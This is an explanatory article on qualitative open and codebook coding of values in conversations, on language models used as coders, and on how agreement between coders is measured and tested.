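# Language models as qualitative coders: open coding and codebook coding of values in conversations

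## What coding is, and what counts as a value in a conversation

Qualitative coding means attaching short labels, or codes, to pieces of text to describe what each piece contains. Sociologists, psychologists and health researchers use it to sort, compare and sometimes count what they find in interviews, field notes and documents. *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues, 2025) adopts the methodologist Johnny Saldaña's definition of a code, which is usually a word or short phrase that sums up a passage. In open coding, which many authors call inductive coding, the coder starts without a list and develops the labels from the material. In codebook coding, or deductive coding, the coder starts with a codebook, which is a fixed list of codes with definitions, examples and rules for when each one applies.

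For most of the method's history, people did the coding by hand. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now be instructed to do both kinds of coding, and over far more text than a research team could read. One use is to find out which values the assistants express in conversation. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this by using Claude models to label hundreds of thousands of Claude conversations. Judging such a study requires knowing what each kind of coding is for and what the coder should count as a value.

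### One exchange, coded twice

Suppose a user writes: "I've worked in the county payroll office for eleven years. It's safe, but I'm bored, and a friend wants me in her furniture-repair business. I have two kids. Should I quit?" The assistant answers: "Only you can decide what the job is worth to you. Before giving notice, work out how many months your savings would cover. You could also ask for part-time hours and try the workshop two days a week. And talk to your family, because they would live with the result too."

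An open coder reads the reply sentence by sentence and writes down whatever label fits, such as "leaving the choice to the user", "checking the savings", "trying before leaving" and "thinking of the family". The second and third labels both describe advice that limits what the user could lose, so the coder may later group them under "keeping a way back", a category nobody had in mind beforehand. Another coder might label the same two sentences "prudence", or read the third sentence as encouragement.

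A second coder works from a codebook with three codes:

| Code | Definition | Apply when the assistant | Do not apply when | Sentences coded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal autonomy | The user's right to make the choice | leaves the decision to the user | the assistant only lists options | First |
| Financial security | A steady income and adequate savings | advises protecting either one | the assistant mentions money without advising on it | Second and third |
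| Personal fulfilment | Work that the user finds satisfying | treats interest or boredom as a reason to stay or go | only the user brings it up | None |

The last row is empty because the assistant ignored the user's complaint of boredom. An open coder could easily miss this, because open coders label what is there. But the codebook has no code for the advice about the family, so someone who saw only the final counts would never learn that the assistant had given it.

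### Open coding in grounded theory

Open coding owes most to grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss presented in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). Most writing on method at the time dealt with how to test theories, but Glaser and Strauss wanted a systematic way to discover them from data. Glaser had already published the central procedure in *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (1965), which described his and Strauss's work on how nurses respond to dying patients.

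Nurses said things like "He was so young", or asked what a patient's children would do without her. The researchers coded such remarks as "social loss", meaning the loss that a nurse thinks the death would be to the patient's family, occupation or society. Glaser's basic rule is to compare each incident, while coding it, with the earlier incidents under the same code. These comparisons soon reveal properties of the category. For example, nurses judged some patients a high loss and others a low one, and their estimates changed because they could see age at once but learned about education only later. After coding for a category three or four times, the analyst has many half-formed ideas. Glaser's second rule is to stop coding at that point and write a memo that works the ideas out while they are fresh. The analyst has no daily quota, and may spend hours on one page or get through twenty in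 half an hour.

Coding for a category ends at saturation, when further incidents add nothing new. Once Glaser and Strauss had established that nurses start from age when they estimate social loss, they stopped coding remarks about age. They did code the case of an 85-year-old woman whom the nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality", since it went against the pattern. Stopping at saturation saves work, but it makes the number of coded incidents a poor measure of how common a category is. Glaser notes that an analyst who also wants to count must go on coding the repeats. He adds that the method does not aim to guarantee that two analysts working separately on the same data will reach the same results.

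Later authors divided the work into named stages. *The Coding Process and Its Challenges* follows Glaser's version, in which the researcher does line-by-line open coding until a core category emerges, then codes selectively to saturate that category and those related to it. Strauss and Juliet Corbin added axial coding between these two stages. In axial coding, the researcher links the open codes and groups them under more abstract categories; "keeping a way back" is a very small example. Selective coding then joins the axial codes at a higher conceptual level, and the theory develops from there, according to CAUL's open textbook *qualitative research*. The sociologist Kathy Charmaz keeps the early stage close to the participants' own meanings. Her *Constructing Grounded Theory* (2006) moves from initial coding, often line by line, to focused coding, in which the researcher tries the most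 telling initial codes on larger amounts of material.

Glaser objected to the added stages and answered Strauss and Corbin's 1990 textbook with his own book, subtitled *Emergence vs. Forcing*. *Grounded Theory as a General Research Methodology* dates the break between the two founders, Glaser and Strauss, to this dispute. Glaser's worry applies to the payroll clerk example. A coder told to find a cause and a consequence for every category will find them for "keeping a way back", whether or not the conversation contains any. Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, were more concerned with how outsiders should judge such work, and proposed adapting the usual scientific criteria to the method's procedures.

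All of these versions require more than labels. Glaser and Strauss ended with a set of connected claims, for example that nurses tend to give more attention to patients they consider a high social loss. Reaching such claims involves theoretical sampling, in which the researcher uses the emerging theory to decide what to look at next. A researcher who suspected that assistants urge caution mainly when a user mentions dependants would look for conversations with childless users who want to quit, either in an existing archive or by collecting new data. Glaser (2004) objected strongly to researchers who borrow the vocabulary and a few techniques and leave out the rest. Charmaz (2012) is more relaxed. She reports Jane Hood's position that nobody may claim to be doing grounded theory without theoretical sampling, but observes that most researchers do not do it. She advises them to use whichever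 strategies help and to be careful about what they claim.

By either standard, a language model that labels passages one at a time is doing open coding and has not produced a grounded theory. Parfenova and colleagues describe their approach as based on grounded theory, but "open coding" is the more accurate name, because the models in their experiments wrote one short code for each quotation and they left the grouping of codes to future work.

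### Codebooks and content analysis

Codebook coding comes mainly from content analysis, which *Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis* (Hsieh and Shannon, 2005) traces back to eighteenth-century Scandinavia. For much of the twentieth century, content analysis was chiefly quantitative. Coders sorted text into explicit categories and described the result with statistics. Klaus Krippendorff, in his 1980 textbook *Content Analysis*, defined it as a technique for making replicable and valid inferences from data to their context. Replicable means that other researchers who apply the same rules to the same text should get the same answer, which Glaser had declined to guarantee.

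Not all content analysis starts with a codebook. Hsieh and Shannon distinguish three types by where the codes come from and illustrate each with an imaginary study of people near the end of life.

In conventional content analysis, the codes come from the data. In one example, a researcher interviews twenty hospice patients about their emotional reactions, openly codes three or four transcripts to develop preliminary codes, and then applies these to all the transcripts, adding a new code when no existing one fits. The method starts much like grounded theory but stops earlier, at a description of the categories. Directed content analysis starts from a theory. To test how well Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief (denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance) describe terminally ill patients, a second researcher writes a working definition of each stage, marks every passage that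 expresses an emotion, and codes the passages by stage. He gives a new label to any passage that fits no stage. Summative content analysis starts from particular words. A third researcher counts "die", "death" and "dying" in fifty conversations between clinicians and patients or families, counts the euphemisms too, and examines who uses which terms and when.

Hsieh and Shannon warn that researchers who use directed content analysis, which starts from a theory, are more likely to find evidence for the theory than against it, and may overlook the context. They recommend that an auditor examine the definitions before the study begins. Marking all the relevant passages before applying any codes gives some further protection, because researchers can still see the text that fits none of the codes.

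Many studies mix the two kinds of coding. Fereday and Muir-Cochrane (2006), in *Demonstrating Rigor Using Thematic Analysis*, used ten focus groups and sixteen policy documents to study how nurses in South Australia use feedback on their performance. Before the analysis, they wrote a codebook based on Alfred Schutz's social theory and gave each code a label, a definition and a description of how to recognise it. They first filed remarks about trust and respect under the code "We-relation", which meant a face-to-face relationship in which both sides can question each other. When similar remarks kept appearing in other sources, they made "trust and respect" a separate code. The terms "inductive" and "deductive" therefore describe steps in a study better than they describe whole studies.

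Open coding finds categories that nobody had listed, but it is a poor basis for counting because the labels drift. A coder might write "prudence" on Monday and "financial caution" on Thursday for what may be the same value. A missing label may also only mean that the coder was attending to something else. With a codebook, the coder checks every text for the same values and can record each one as present or absent, so the shares can be compared between groups of conversations. However, the coder will miss any value that isn't in the codebook.

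### Whose values, and what kind

Psychologists have long had lists of values, drawn up to describe people, that could serve as codebooks. Milton Rokeach's 1973 definition, quoted in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, describes a value as an enduring belief that some way of acting, or some end state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. In his survey, described in *Values Theory and Research*, people rank eighteen "instrumental" values, such as honesty and politeness, and eighteen "terminal" values, such as freedom and equality.

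Shalom Schwartz built on this work. In *Basic Human Values*, he defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He derives ten values from what people need as organisms, what social interaction requires, and what groups need to survive. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) later divided the ten into nineteen and tested the longer list on 6,059 people in ten countries.

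| Value | What it aims at | Narrower values in the 2012 list |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Undivided |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Undivided |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Undivided |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (borders on security) |
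| Security | Safety and stability of self, relationships and society | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Tradition; humility (borders on benevolence) |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

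Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones far apart. In the payroll clerk's dilemma, security is on one side of the circle, and stimulation and self-direction are on the other. The borders between values are partly conventional. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuum of colours and has called his own division of it arbitrary, so anyone who turns the list into a codebook has to write rules for telling neighbouring values apart. His own rule for conformity and tradition is that conformity means giving way to people one deals with, such as parents or bosses, while tradition means giving way to customs and ideas.

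A single reply from an assistant cannot show an enduring belief or a goal that holds across situations. Huang and colleagues therefore use a less demanding definition, under which an AI value is a normative consideration (one about what is good or ought to be done) that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response. They identify these values from what the model writes and make no claim about its intrinsic properties. An expressed value, the matching term for any speaker, is a normative consideration that a message states or shows, whatever the speaker may hold inwardly. These definitions are broad enough to include "clarity" and "professionalism", which are not on Schwartz's list. Huang and colleagues considered excluding the ordinary helpfulness expected of any assistant, but kept it because such service values make up much of what Claude expresses.

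A speaker states a value by naming a consideration as a reason, and shows one by giving advice or framing that favours the consideration without saying so. The assistant that told the clerk to check her savings showed concern for financial security. It would have stated that value if it had added that a steady income matters when you have children. Huang and colleagues wrote a separate, narrower prompt for stated values only, and tried it and the broad prompt on examples from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In one, a user demanded proof that Islam forbids currency trading, and the assistant laid out both scholarly opinions and suggested asking a qualified scholar. The broad prompt yielded "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise", while the narrow one yielded only "epistemic humility" and "deference to expertise". For a user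 who wanted shorter product titles, the broad prompt yielded four values, including "efficiency", and the narrow one yielded none.

Values that are shown rather than stated take more guesswork to code. Huang and colleagues justify coding them with revealed preference, the economist Paul Samuelson's idea that people's choices reveal what they want. An economist watching a shopper can see what else was on the shelf, but a coder has to imagine the other replies the assistant might have given, and two coders may imagine different ones.

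For users, the team set a stricter rule to respect privacy and counted only values that a user states. If someone choosing between a resort and a campsite for a family reunion says that the trip should strengthen family bonds, "family bonds" counts, but a concern for poorer relatives inferred from a mention of prices does not. Text that a user pastes in for editing counts only if the user wrote it. Under this rule, the clerk's "I'm bored" is probably enough for a code such as "interesting work", while "I have two kids" is only a fact. Because the rules for users and assistants differ, their totals can't be compared. Huang and colleagues found no human value in 54.9% of conversations and no AI value in 1.4%, and they attribute this gap to the difference in what they counted.

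Deciding whether a value belongs to the assistant or the user is hardest when the assistant writes on someone's behalf. If a user asks for a prayer, religious devotion guides the wording and so meets the definition of an AI value, but the devotion is presumably the user's. Huang and colleagues' reviewers found this problem worse with marketing copy and other "real-world" writing than with short stories.

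## How agreement between coders is measured

When an assistant writes a prayer for a user, two careful coders may disagree about whether to record devotion as one of the assistant's values. To measure how often coders disagree, researchers have two or more people code the same texts independently and compare the results. High agreement suggests that people understand the codes in much the same way, but it doesn't show that the codes are correct, because two coders can share a misreading. Low agreement is a more serious problem, because the counts then depend on who did the coding.

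The same comparison works for a model coder. A researcher measures how well the model's labels match a person's, then compares the result with the human benchmark, the level of agreement between trained people on the same task.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose two coders each mark 100 conversations yes or no for "harm prevention" and give the same answer for 92 of them. Their percent agreement, the number of matching answers divided by the number of conversations, is 92%. Percent agreement can be high by chance, because coders who rarely say yes will match on most conversations whatever they read. Two people who each picked ten conversations at random would still match on about 82 of the 100.

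Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder says yes. If each coder says yes to 10 of 100 conversations, with 6 in common, they disagree on 8, so Pₒ is 0.92. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of conversations and both say no in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so Pₑ is 0.82 and kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. If each coder says yes to 50 conversations, with 46 in common, they still disagree on 8, but Pₑ falls to 0.5 and kappa rises to 0.84.

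Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. *krippendorffsalpha*, an article on an R software package, gives the full formulas for both for numerical data. Dₒ is calculated by comparing the labels that different coders gave to the same text, and Dₑ by comparing every pair of labels in the study, whichever texts they belong to. With yes-or-no codes, a pair counts as 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. In the rare-code case above, Dₒ is 0.08. The coders produced 200 labels, of which 20 were yes, so Dₑ, the probability that two labels drawn at random differ, is 2 × 20 × 180 / (200 × 199) = 0.181. Alpha is 1 − 0.08 / 0.181 = 0.56, the same as kappa to two decimals.

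The two statistics are usually close in simple cases like this one, but alpha also handles more than two coders, missing labels and ratings on a scale. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) writes that alpha originated in content analysis but recommends it wherever two or more methods of generating data are applied to the same objects. That would include a person and a language model coding the same conversations.

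### Rare codes and long codebooks

Kappa can be modest when percent agreement is high, which some researchers consider a defect. The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no code, it sets chance agreement, Pₑ, at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. When q is 0.1, Pₑ is only 0.18, and the same 92 matches give an AC1 of 0.90.

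Other measures leave out the conversations that both coders answered no. F1 suits cases where one coder, often a person, serves as the reference for the other. It combines precision (the share of the model's yes answers that the reference confirms) with recall (the share of the reference's yes answers that the model finds). It equals twice the number of shared yes answers divided by the two coders' combined number of yes answers. The Jaccard index divides the number of items both coders marked by the number that at least one of them marked.

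| Measure | 10 yes answers each, 6 in common | 50 yes answers each, 46 in common |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Jaccard index | 0.43 | 0.85 |

Published results also vary with the choice of measure. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1 models to code public chat logs. For one code, "scaffolding", meaning help that leaves part of the work to the user, it compared the model's labels for 180 assistant turns with labels that people had confirmed. Accuracy (percent agreement) was 0.86, F1 was 0.91 and AC1 was 0.79, but the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two sets of yes-or-no answers, was only 0.59. Working back from the published figures gives 129 turns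 where model and people both said yes and 26 where both said no, and kappa for those counts is also 0.59.

The sample contributed to the gap because the model had marked 80% of the audited turns as scaffolding, compared with 32% of all assistant turns in the logs. When nearly every turn is marked yes, coders can easily reach a high F1 without reaching a high kappa. If a study reports the four counts (both coders yes, both no, only the first yes, and only the second yes), readers can calculate whichever statistic they prefer.

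Long codebooks make the problem of shared "no" answers much worse. If two coders using a 339-code codebook each mark four codes for a conversation, with none in common, they disagree on eight codes and agree that the other 331 are absent. Percent agreement is then 331 / 339, or 97.6%. Each coder used 1.2% of the codes, so chance agreement is 97.7% and kappa is −0.01. AC1 is 0.98 despite the lack of overlap, while the Jaccard index is zero.

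MASI ("measuring agreement on set-valued items") refines the Jaccard index for coders who mark several codes per text. Rebecca Passonneau designed it so that an omission lowers the score less than a conflict does. It multiplies the Jaccard index by 1 if the two sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has codes the other lacks, and by 0 if they share nothing. Suppose one coder marks autonomy, honesty, safety and clarity. If a second coder marks the same codes but leaves out clarity, MASI is 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.50. If the second coder replaces clarity with patience, it is 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.20. Neither MASI nor the Jaccard index corrects for chance by itself, but either can be used to measure the differences from which alpha is calculated. Both count "prudence" and "financial caution" as a complete mismatch, so comparing two open code lists requires other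 methods.

### Cut-offs

The most cited scale for interpreting kappa comes from the biostatisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. In 1977 they called agreement slight for a kappa of up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80, and almost perfect above that. They described these divisions as arbitrary. Krippendorff is stricter, and in his textbook he advises researchers to rely on variables with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. He also advises them to choose the standard according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

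By these scales, agreement in the rare-code example is moderate and too low for Krippendorff to use the data. Someone who applied the Landis and Koch labels to AC1 would call the same coding almost perfect. Kappa also varies by chance with which conversations are sampled. By the usual large-sample approximation, a kappa of 0.56 from 100 conversations has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.85, which runs from "fair" to "almost perfect". Even the common-code example has an interval of about 0.73 to 0.95.

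Research teams also set their own scales. Chen and colleagues treated an F1 of about 0.70 as acceptable for a rare label, 0.80 as strong and 0.90 as very strong. For AC1 and the Matthews coefficient, they used thresholds of 0.60 and 0.80. Agreement on their scaffolding code was therefore very strong by one measure and just short of substantial by another.

Comparing a model with people doing the same task is more informative than any of these labels. A model that reaches 0.60 has done about as well as anyone could expect if trained coders reach 0.62, but has missed a good deal that people can see if they reach 0.90.

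### Units, number of codes and training

The size of the text being coded, called the unit of analysis, can change measured agreement even when the coders' judgments stay the same. In the payroll clerk example, suppose one coder marks "financial security" on the second and third sentences of the assistant's reply and another marks it only on the second. They agree if the unit is the whole reply, but if the unit is the sentence, they agree on three of the four sentences, with a kappa of 0.5. Smaller units also lower the base rate, because a value that appears somewhere in a conversation is absent from most of its sentences.

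Coders have more ways to disagree when a codebook has more codes. If "prudence" and "financial caution" are merged, coders who mixed them up count as agreeing, but the study loses a distinction that may have mattered. Krippendorff notes that alpha can be used to calculate how much reliability a study gains or loses by merging categories. A researcher who tries several mergers and reports only the best figure will overstate how well the codebook works, so it is safer to choose the mergers on one set of texts and measure agreement on another.

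When there are many codes, a high overall agreement figure can hide a lot of disagreement, so a conclusion about a particular value needs the figure for that value. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two people coded 300 records of how organisations responded to AI failures, using 32 codes and at most five per record. Their kappa was 0.76 pooled over all the codes, but only 0.17 for the code "Conflict of Interest Protections". They chose exactly the same set of codes for 81 records, or 27%.

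Bayerl and Paul (2011), in *What Determines Inter-Coder Agreement in Manual Annotations?*, pooled the results of many annotation studies and found that agreement varied with the number of categories, the coders' training and its intensity, the purpose of the annotation, and the way each study calculated percent agreement. Training raises agreement partly by removing misunderstandings. It can also raise agreement by teaching coders habits that aren't in the codebook, such as always counting a referral to a doctor as "harm prevention". A new team working from the same written codebook would not reproduce that increase, and neither would a model, which has only the written instructions and any examples in its prompt.

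### Blind coding, reconciliation and acceptance review

People can check a model's labels in several ways, and the percentages that come out do not mean the same thing.

In blind coding, people label the texts without seeing the model's labels. Popchanovska and colleagues gave two annotators the same instructions as the model, GPT-5-mini, and neither annotator saw the model's labels or the other's. Pooled kappa was 0.84 and 0.88 between the model and each annotator, higher than the 0.76 between the two annotators. The Jaccard index was also higher between the model and each annotator (0.76 and 0.81) than between the two annotators (0.66). This is good evidence that the model applied the codes about as consistently as a person would.

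The annotators, however, read lists of actions that GPT-5-mini had extracted from the news articles, not the articles themselves, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model missed or distorted any actions. The team tested the extraction separately, using Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, and found 86.7% of 375 extracted statements faithful to the source. A study of values would have the same limitation if its human coders read a model's summaries instead of the conversations.

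In reconciliation, coders work independently and then discuss their disagreements until they settle on one label. Chen and colleagues had two authors do this for their validation cases. Discussion catches slips and exposes vague definitions, and the settled labels make a better reference for judging a model than one person's first attempt. But agreement after discussion is high by design, and sometimes one coder just gives in, so only agreement measured before discussion shows how reproducible the coding is.

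In acceptance review, people see the model's label and say whether it is reasonable. This is quick and catches plainly wrong labels, but many texts support several reasonable labels. A reviewer might accept "prudence", "financial security" or "keeping a way back" for the advice that the clerk check her savings. In the example with 339 codes, each coder might well accept all four of the other's codes, which would give an acceptance rate of 100% with a kappa of about zero. Reviewers who look only at the labels they are shown may also overlook missing ones.

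Seeing a label also changes people's judgement, because they tend to stay close to the first answer they see. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured it in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with a codebook of 20 labels. Five people coded each excerpt in each condition, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

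The control group coded without seeing any suggestions. Three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as a plain list, as a list described as coming from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. In the control group, a majority of coders chose 40% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 81% to 87% in the groups that saw them. Telling coders that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this shift. When only labels chosen by all five coders counted, the overlap with GPT-4 was 8% in the control group and 28% to 38% in the others.

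Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same comparison. The study's findings also differed between the two conditions. The majority gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts in the blind condition and to 19 after seeing GPT-4's list, so it went from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to tied for second most common.

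GPT-4's suggestions didn't save time. Blind coders spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt, while the assisted groups spent 66 to 79 seconds, although they also had to rate the suggestions. People who saw suggestions generally reported more confidence in their answers. Their failure rate on questions that tested basic understanding did not change significantly, so carelessness is probably not the main explanation.

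The experiment cannot show how much of the shift was error. With 20 labels to keep in mind, some coders may have accepted a label they had overlooked and would have agreed with on reflection. But an ordinary acceptance review cannot separate a useful reminder from undue influence either. Both models predate 2025, so their low scores against blind coders are out of date. The effect on people may well persist with better models, though Schroeder and colleagues note that experts might resist suggestions more than online workers did.

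Reviewers who have all seen the same suggestions will also agree more with one another, so their kappa can't replace a human benchmark. Agreement with a second model can't replace one either, because GPT-4 and Llama matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, better than either matched the majority label of blind human coders. A team that wants people to see the model's labels can have them record their own labels first and keep both versions.

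### Testing whether a model can replace a coder

Even after careful blind coding, a kappa or F1 score is not enough to decide whether a model may replace human coders. There is no general threshold, and the best attainable score depends on the task, since individual coders also disagree with the majority. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It requires at least three human coders and usually 50 to 100 texts. For each coder, it compares how well the model and that coder represent the rest of the panel.

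The researcher leaves out one coder at a time and checks, for each text, whether the model or the left-out coder agrees better with the remaining coders. Suppose Ana, Ben and the model mark "harm prevention" in a conversation and Chloe does not. With Chloe left out, the model matches both remaining coders and Chloe matches neither, so the model does better. With Ana left out, the model and Ana each match Ben but not Chloe, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

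For each coder, this gives the proportion of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the proportion on which the person does at least as well as the model. A statistical test then checks whether the model's proportion exceeds the person's minus a margin, ε, which reflects the cost and effort saved by using the model. The model passes if it meets this criterion for at least half the coders, after a correction for running several tests.

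The margin can decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled coders such as trained students, and 0.1 for online workers. Suppose that over 100 conversations one coder does better than the model 15 times, the model does better 8 times, and they tie 77 times. The proportion of conversations in which each does at least as well as the other is 0.85 for the model and 0.92 for the coder. With a margin of 0.2 the model wins (p is about 0.004), but with a margin of 0.1 it does not (p is about 0.27). A win therefore means that the model is not much worse than the person, and the allowed gap is larger when the person is an expensive expert.

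Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which are now several generations old. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. Results varied a lot within a task. One dataset rated replies to questions from queer young people on ten aspects of emotional support. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other aspects. A study of values should therefore run the test separately for each value it measures.

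A pass also depends on the quality of the human panel. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on a task with 16 categories of word association, although it matched the human majority only 39% of the time. The human coders agreed with each other in 33% of comparisons. When human coders are unreliable and there are many categories, the model and the left-out coder often both fail to match the other coders' labels, and these ties help the model pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend using a small margin in such cases and reporting human agreement and the model's accuracy.

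The original test needs the same coders to label the same texts, which is often impractical in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly samples texts with three human labels each, replaces one label per text with the model's, and compares alpha before and after. By default, replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so passing requires evidence that alpha stays above 0.56 with the model included. In simulations where the correct labels were known, this version accepted more of the models that outperformed the human coders than the original test did, while wrongly accepting worse models at the same rate.

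Omar and colleagues applied it to 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, and to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) when each used its best prompt. In 49 of the 71 passes, agreement was higher with the model's label than with the human label it replaced. No model passed on a dataset about loneliness where people reached an alpha of 0.90 and the best result with a model was 0.61.

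A pass means almost nothing when human coders agree very little. In the simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is under 0.2. A pass also doesn't show that a model represents everyone on the panel. If most coders see paternalism where a minority sees care, a model that always sides with the majority is likely to pass. When such differences matter in a study, Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group of coders separately.

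They find that about 100 texts are often enough for a verdict. That may not hold for rare values, because a random sample of 100 conversations will contain only about two examples of a value that appears in 2% of them. The researcher then has to code many more conversations or deliberately pick ones that are likely to contain the value. Picking them deliberately changes the value's base rate in the sample, which affects every chance-corrected measure of agreement.

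## How far human coders agree about values

Human agreement is the benchmark for a model coder, and for values it is low. Most published agreement figures lie between 0.4 and 0.6, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. The figures also measure slightly different things, depending on who coded, what the coders read and what counted as agreement.

### Crowdworkers and short arguments

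*Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first dataset of arguments labelled for the values behind them. It has 5,270 short arguments, all but 250 from a US source. Each consists of a conclusion and a premise for or against it. For example, one argument concludes "We should adopt an austerity regime" on the premise that austerity would help to reduce the deficit. The codebook lists 54 values in 20 categories, and 19 of the categories come from Schwartz's 2012 list.

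The coders were US-based workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. For each argument, they answered yes or no to whether each of the 54 values, such as having no debts or being responsible, could be the speaker's answer to "Why is that good?" The team told them that one to five values per argument were typical. It first gave each worker at most three tasks, rejected 5% of this work because the workers had ignored the instructions, and then chose 27 people to do most of the coding. At least three of them coded each argument. Alpha averaged 0.49 across the values.

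If each coder finds a value in 10% of arguments, an alpha of 0.49 means that when one coder marks it, a second coder marks it only about 54% of the time. The workload explains some of this disagreement, since coders spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on an argument, or about three seconds per value. Kiesel and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to the difficulty of judging 54 values at once, and noticed that coders sometimes confused values even though they had descriptions of them.

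*The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the collection to 9,324 arguments. The new sources included an online consultation on the future of Europe, *New York Times* editorials and the *Nahj al-Balagha*, a collection of Islamic sermons and sayings. Thirteen of the 27 original workers returned and coded 4,780 new arguments with the same interface. Alpha was 0.41, so their earlier practice did not raise agreement, although some of the new texts were probably harder. An expert on values then reviewed 727 arguments on which the workers had disagreed.

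### Experts and political texts

In *ValuesML*, Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026) recruited 66 researchers who study values to code 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts (74,231 sentences in nine languages). The coders highlighted passages that expressed a value and labeled each with one or more of Schwartz's 19 values. Most texts (82%) had two coders, and another 12% had one.

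In training, coders studied a guide, practised on flashcards that became harder over four levels, and then all coded the same speech by the president of the European Commission so that each language team could compare its results. During the year of coding, the team leaders met weekly to settle difficult cases and added their decisions to the guide.

Alpha was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 after the team merged them into Schwartz's original ten. If all values were equally common, two coders would have chosen the same value about 51% of the time from the list of 19 and 59% from the list of ten. Merging therefore removed only a small part of the disagreement, because most of it was between different broad values rather than within one, such as between personal and societal security. In the Italian team, merging raised alpha by only 0.001.

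Agreement varied much more between the language teams than between the two lists of values. On the ten values, alpha was 0.696 for Greek and 0.685 for French, but 0.409 for English and 0.367 for German, even though every team had the same guide and training. Team size alone doesn't explain the differences, though small teams may develop shared habits more easily. The Greek team had five coders and the German and English teams had ten each, but the Dutch team had only four and reached 0.411. The teams also read different texts, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap came from the coders.

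### Whether a value is present, and which one

All of these expert figures leave out disagreement about whether a passage expresses a value at all. Scharfbillig and colleagues compared two coders' labels only where their highlighted passages shared at least half their words. If one coder highlights the advice that the payroll clerk check her savings and labels it "security", while another highlights nothing, the figures don't count that disagreement. The 0.546 measures how well experts agree on which value a passage expresses when both have decided that it expresses one.

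The yes-or-no questions in the argument datasets mix the two kinds of disagreement. Alpha falls when a coder overlooks a value, and also when a coder notices it but picks a different label for it from the list.

None of these studies separately reports how well coders agree on whether a text contains a value at all, but there are signs that coders find this difficult to judge. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about a third of texts had an identifiable value, so their team leaders chose news articles that looked likely to contain some. Even then, the Hebrew team marked values more often than the French team. The texts may account for this, but Scharfbillig and colleagues also mention differences in how readily coders see a value. A study that samples ordinary conversations with an assistant doesn't preselect texts in this way, so it needs to measure agreement on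 presence separately.

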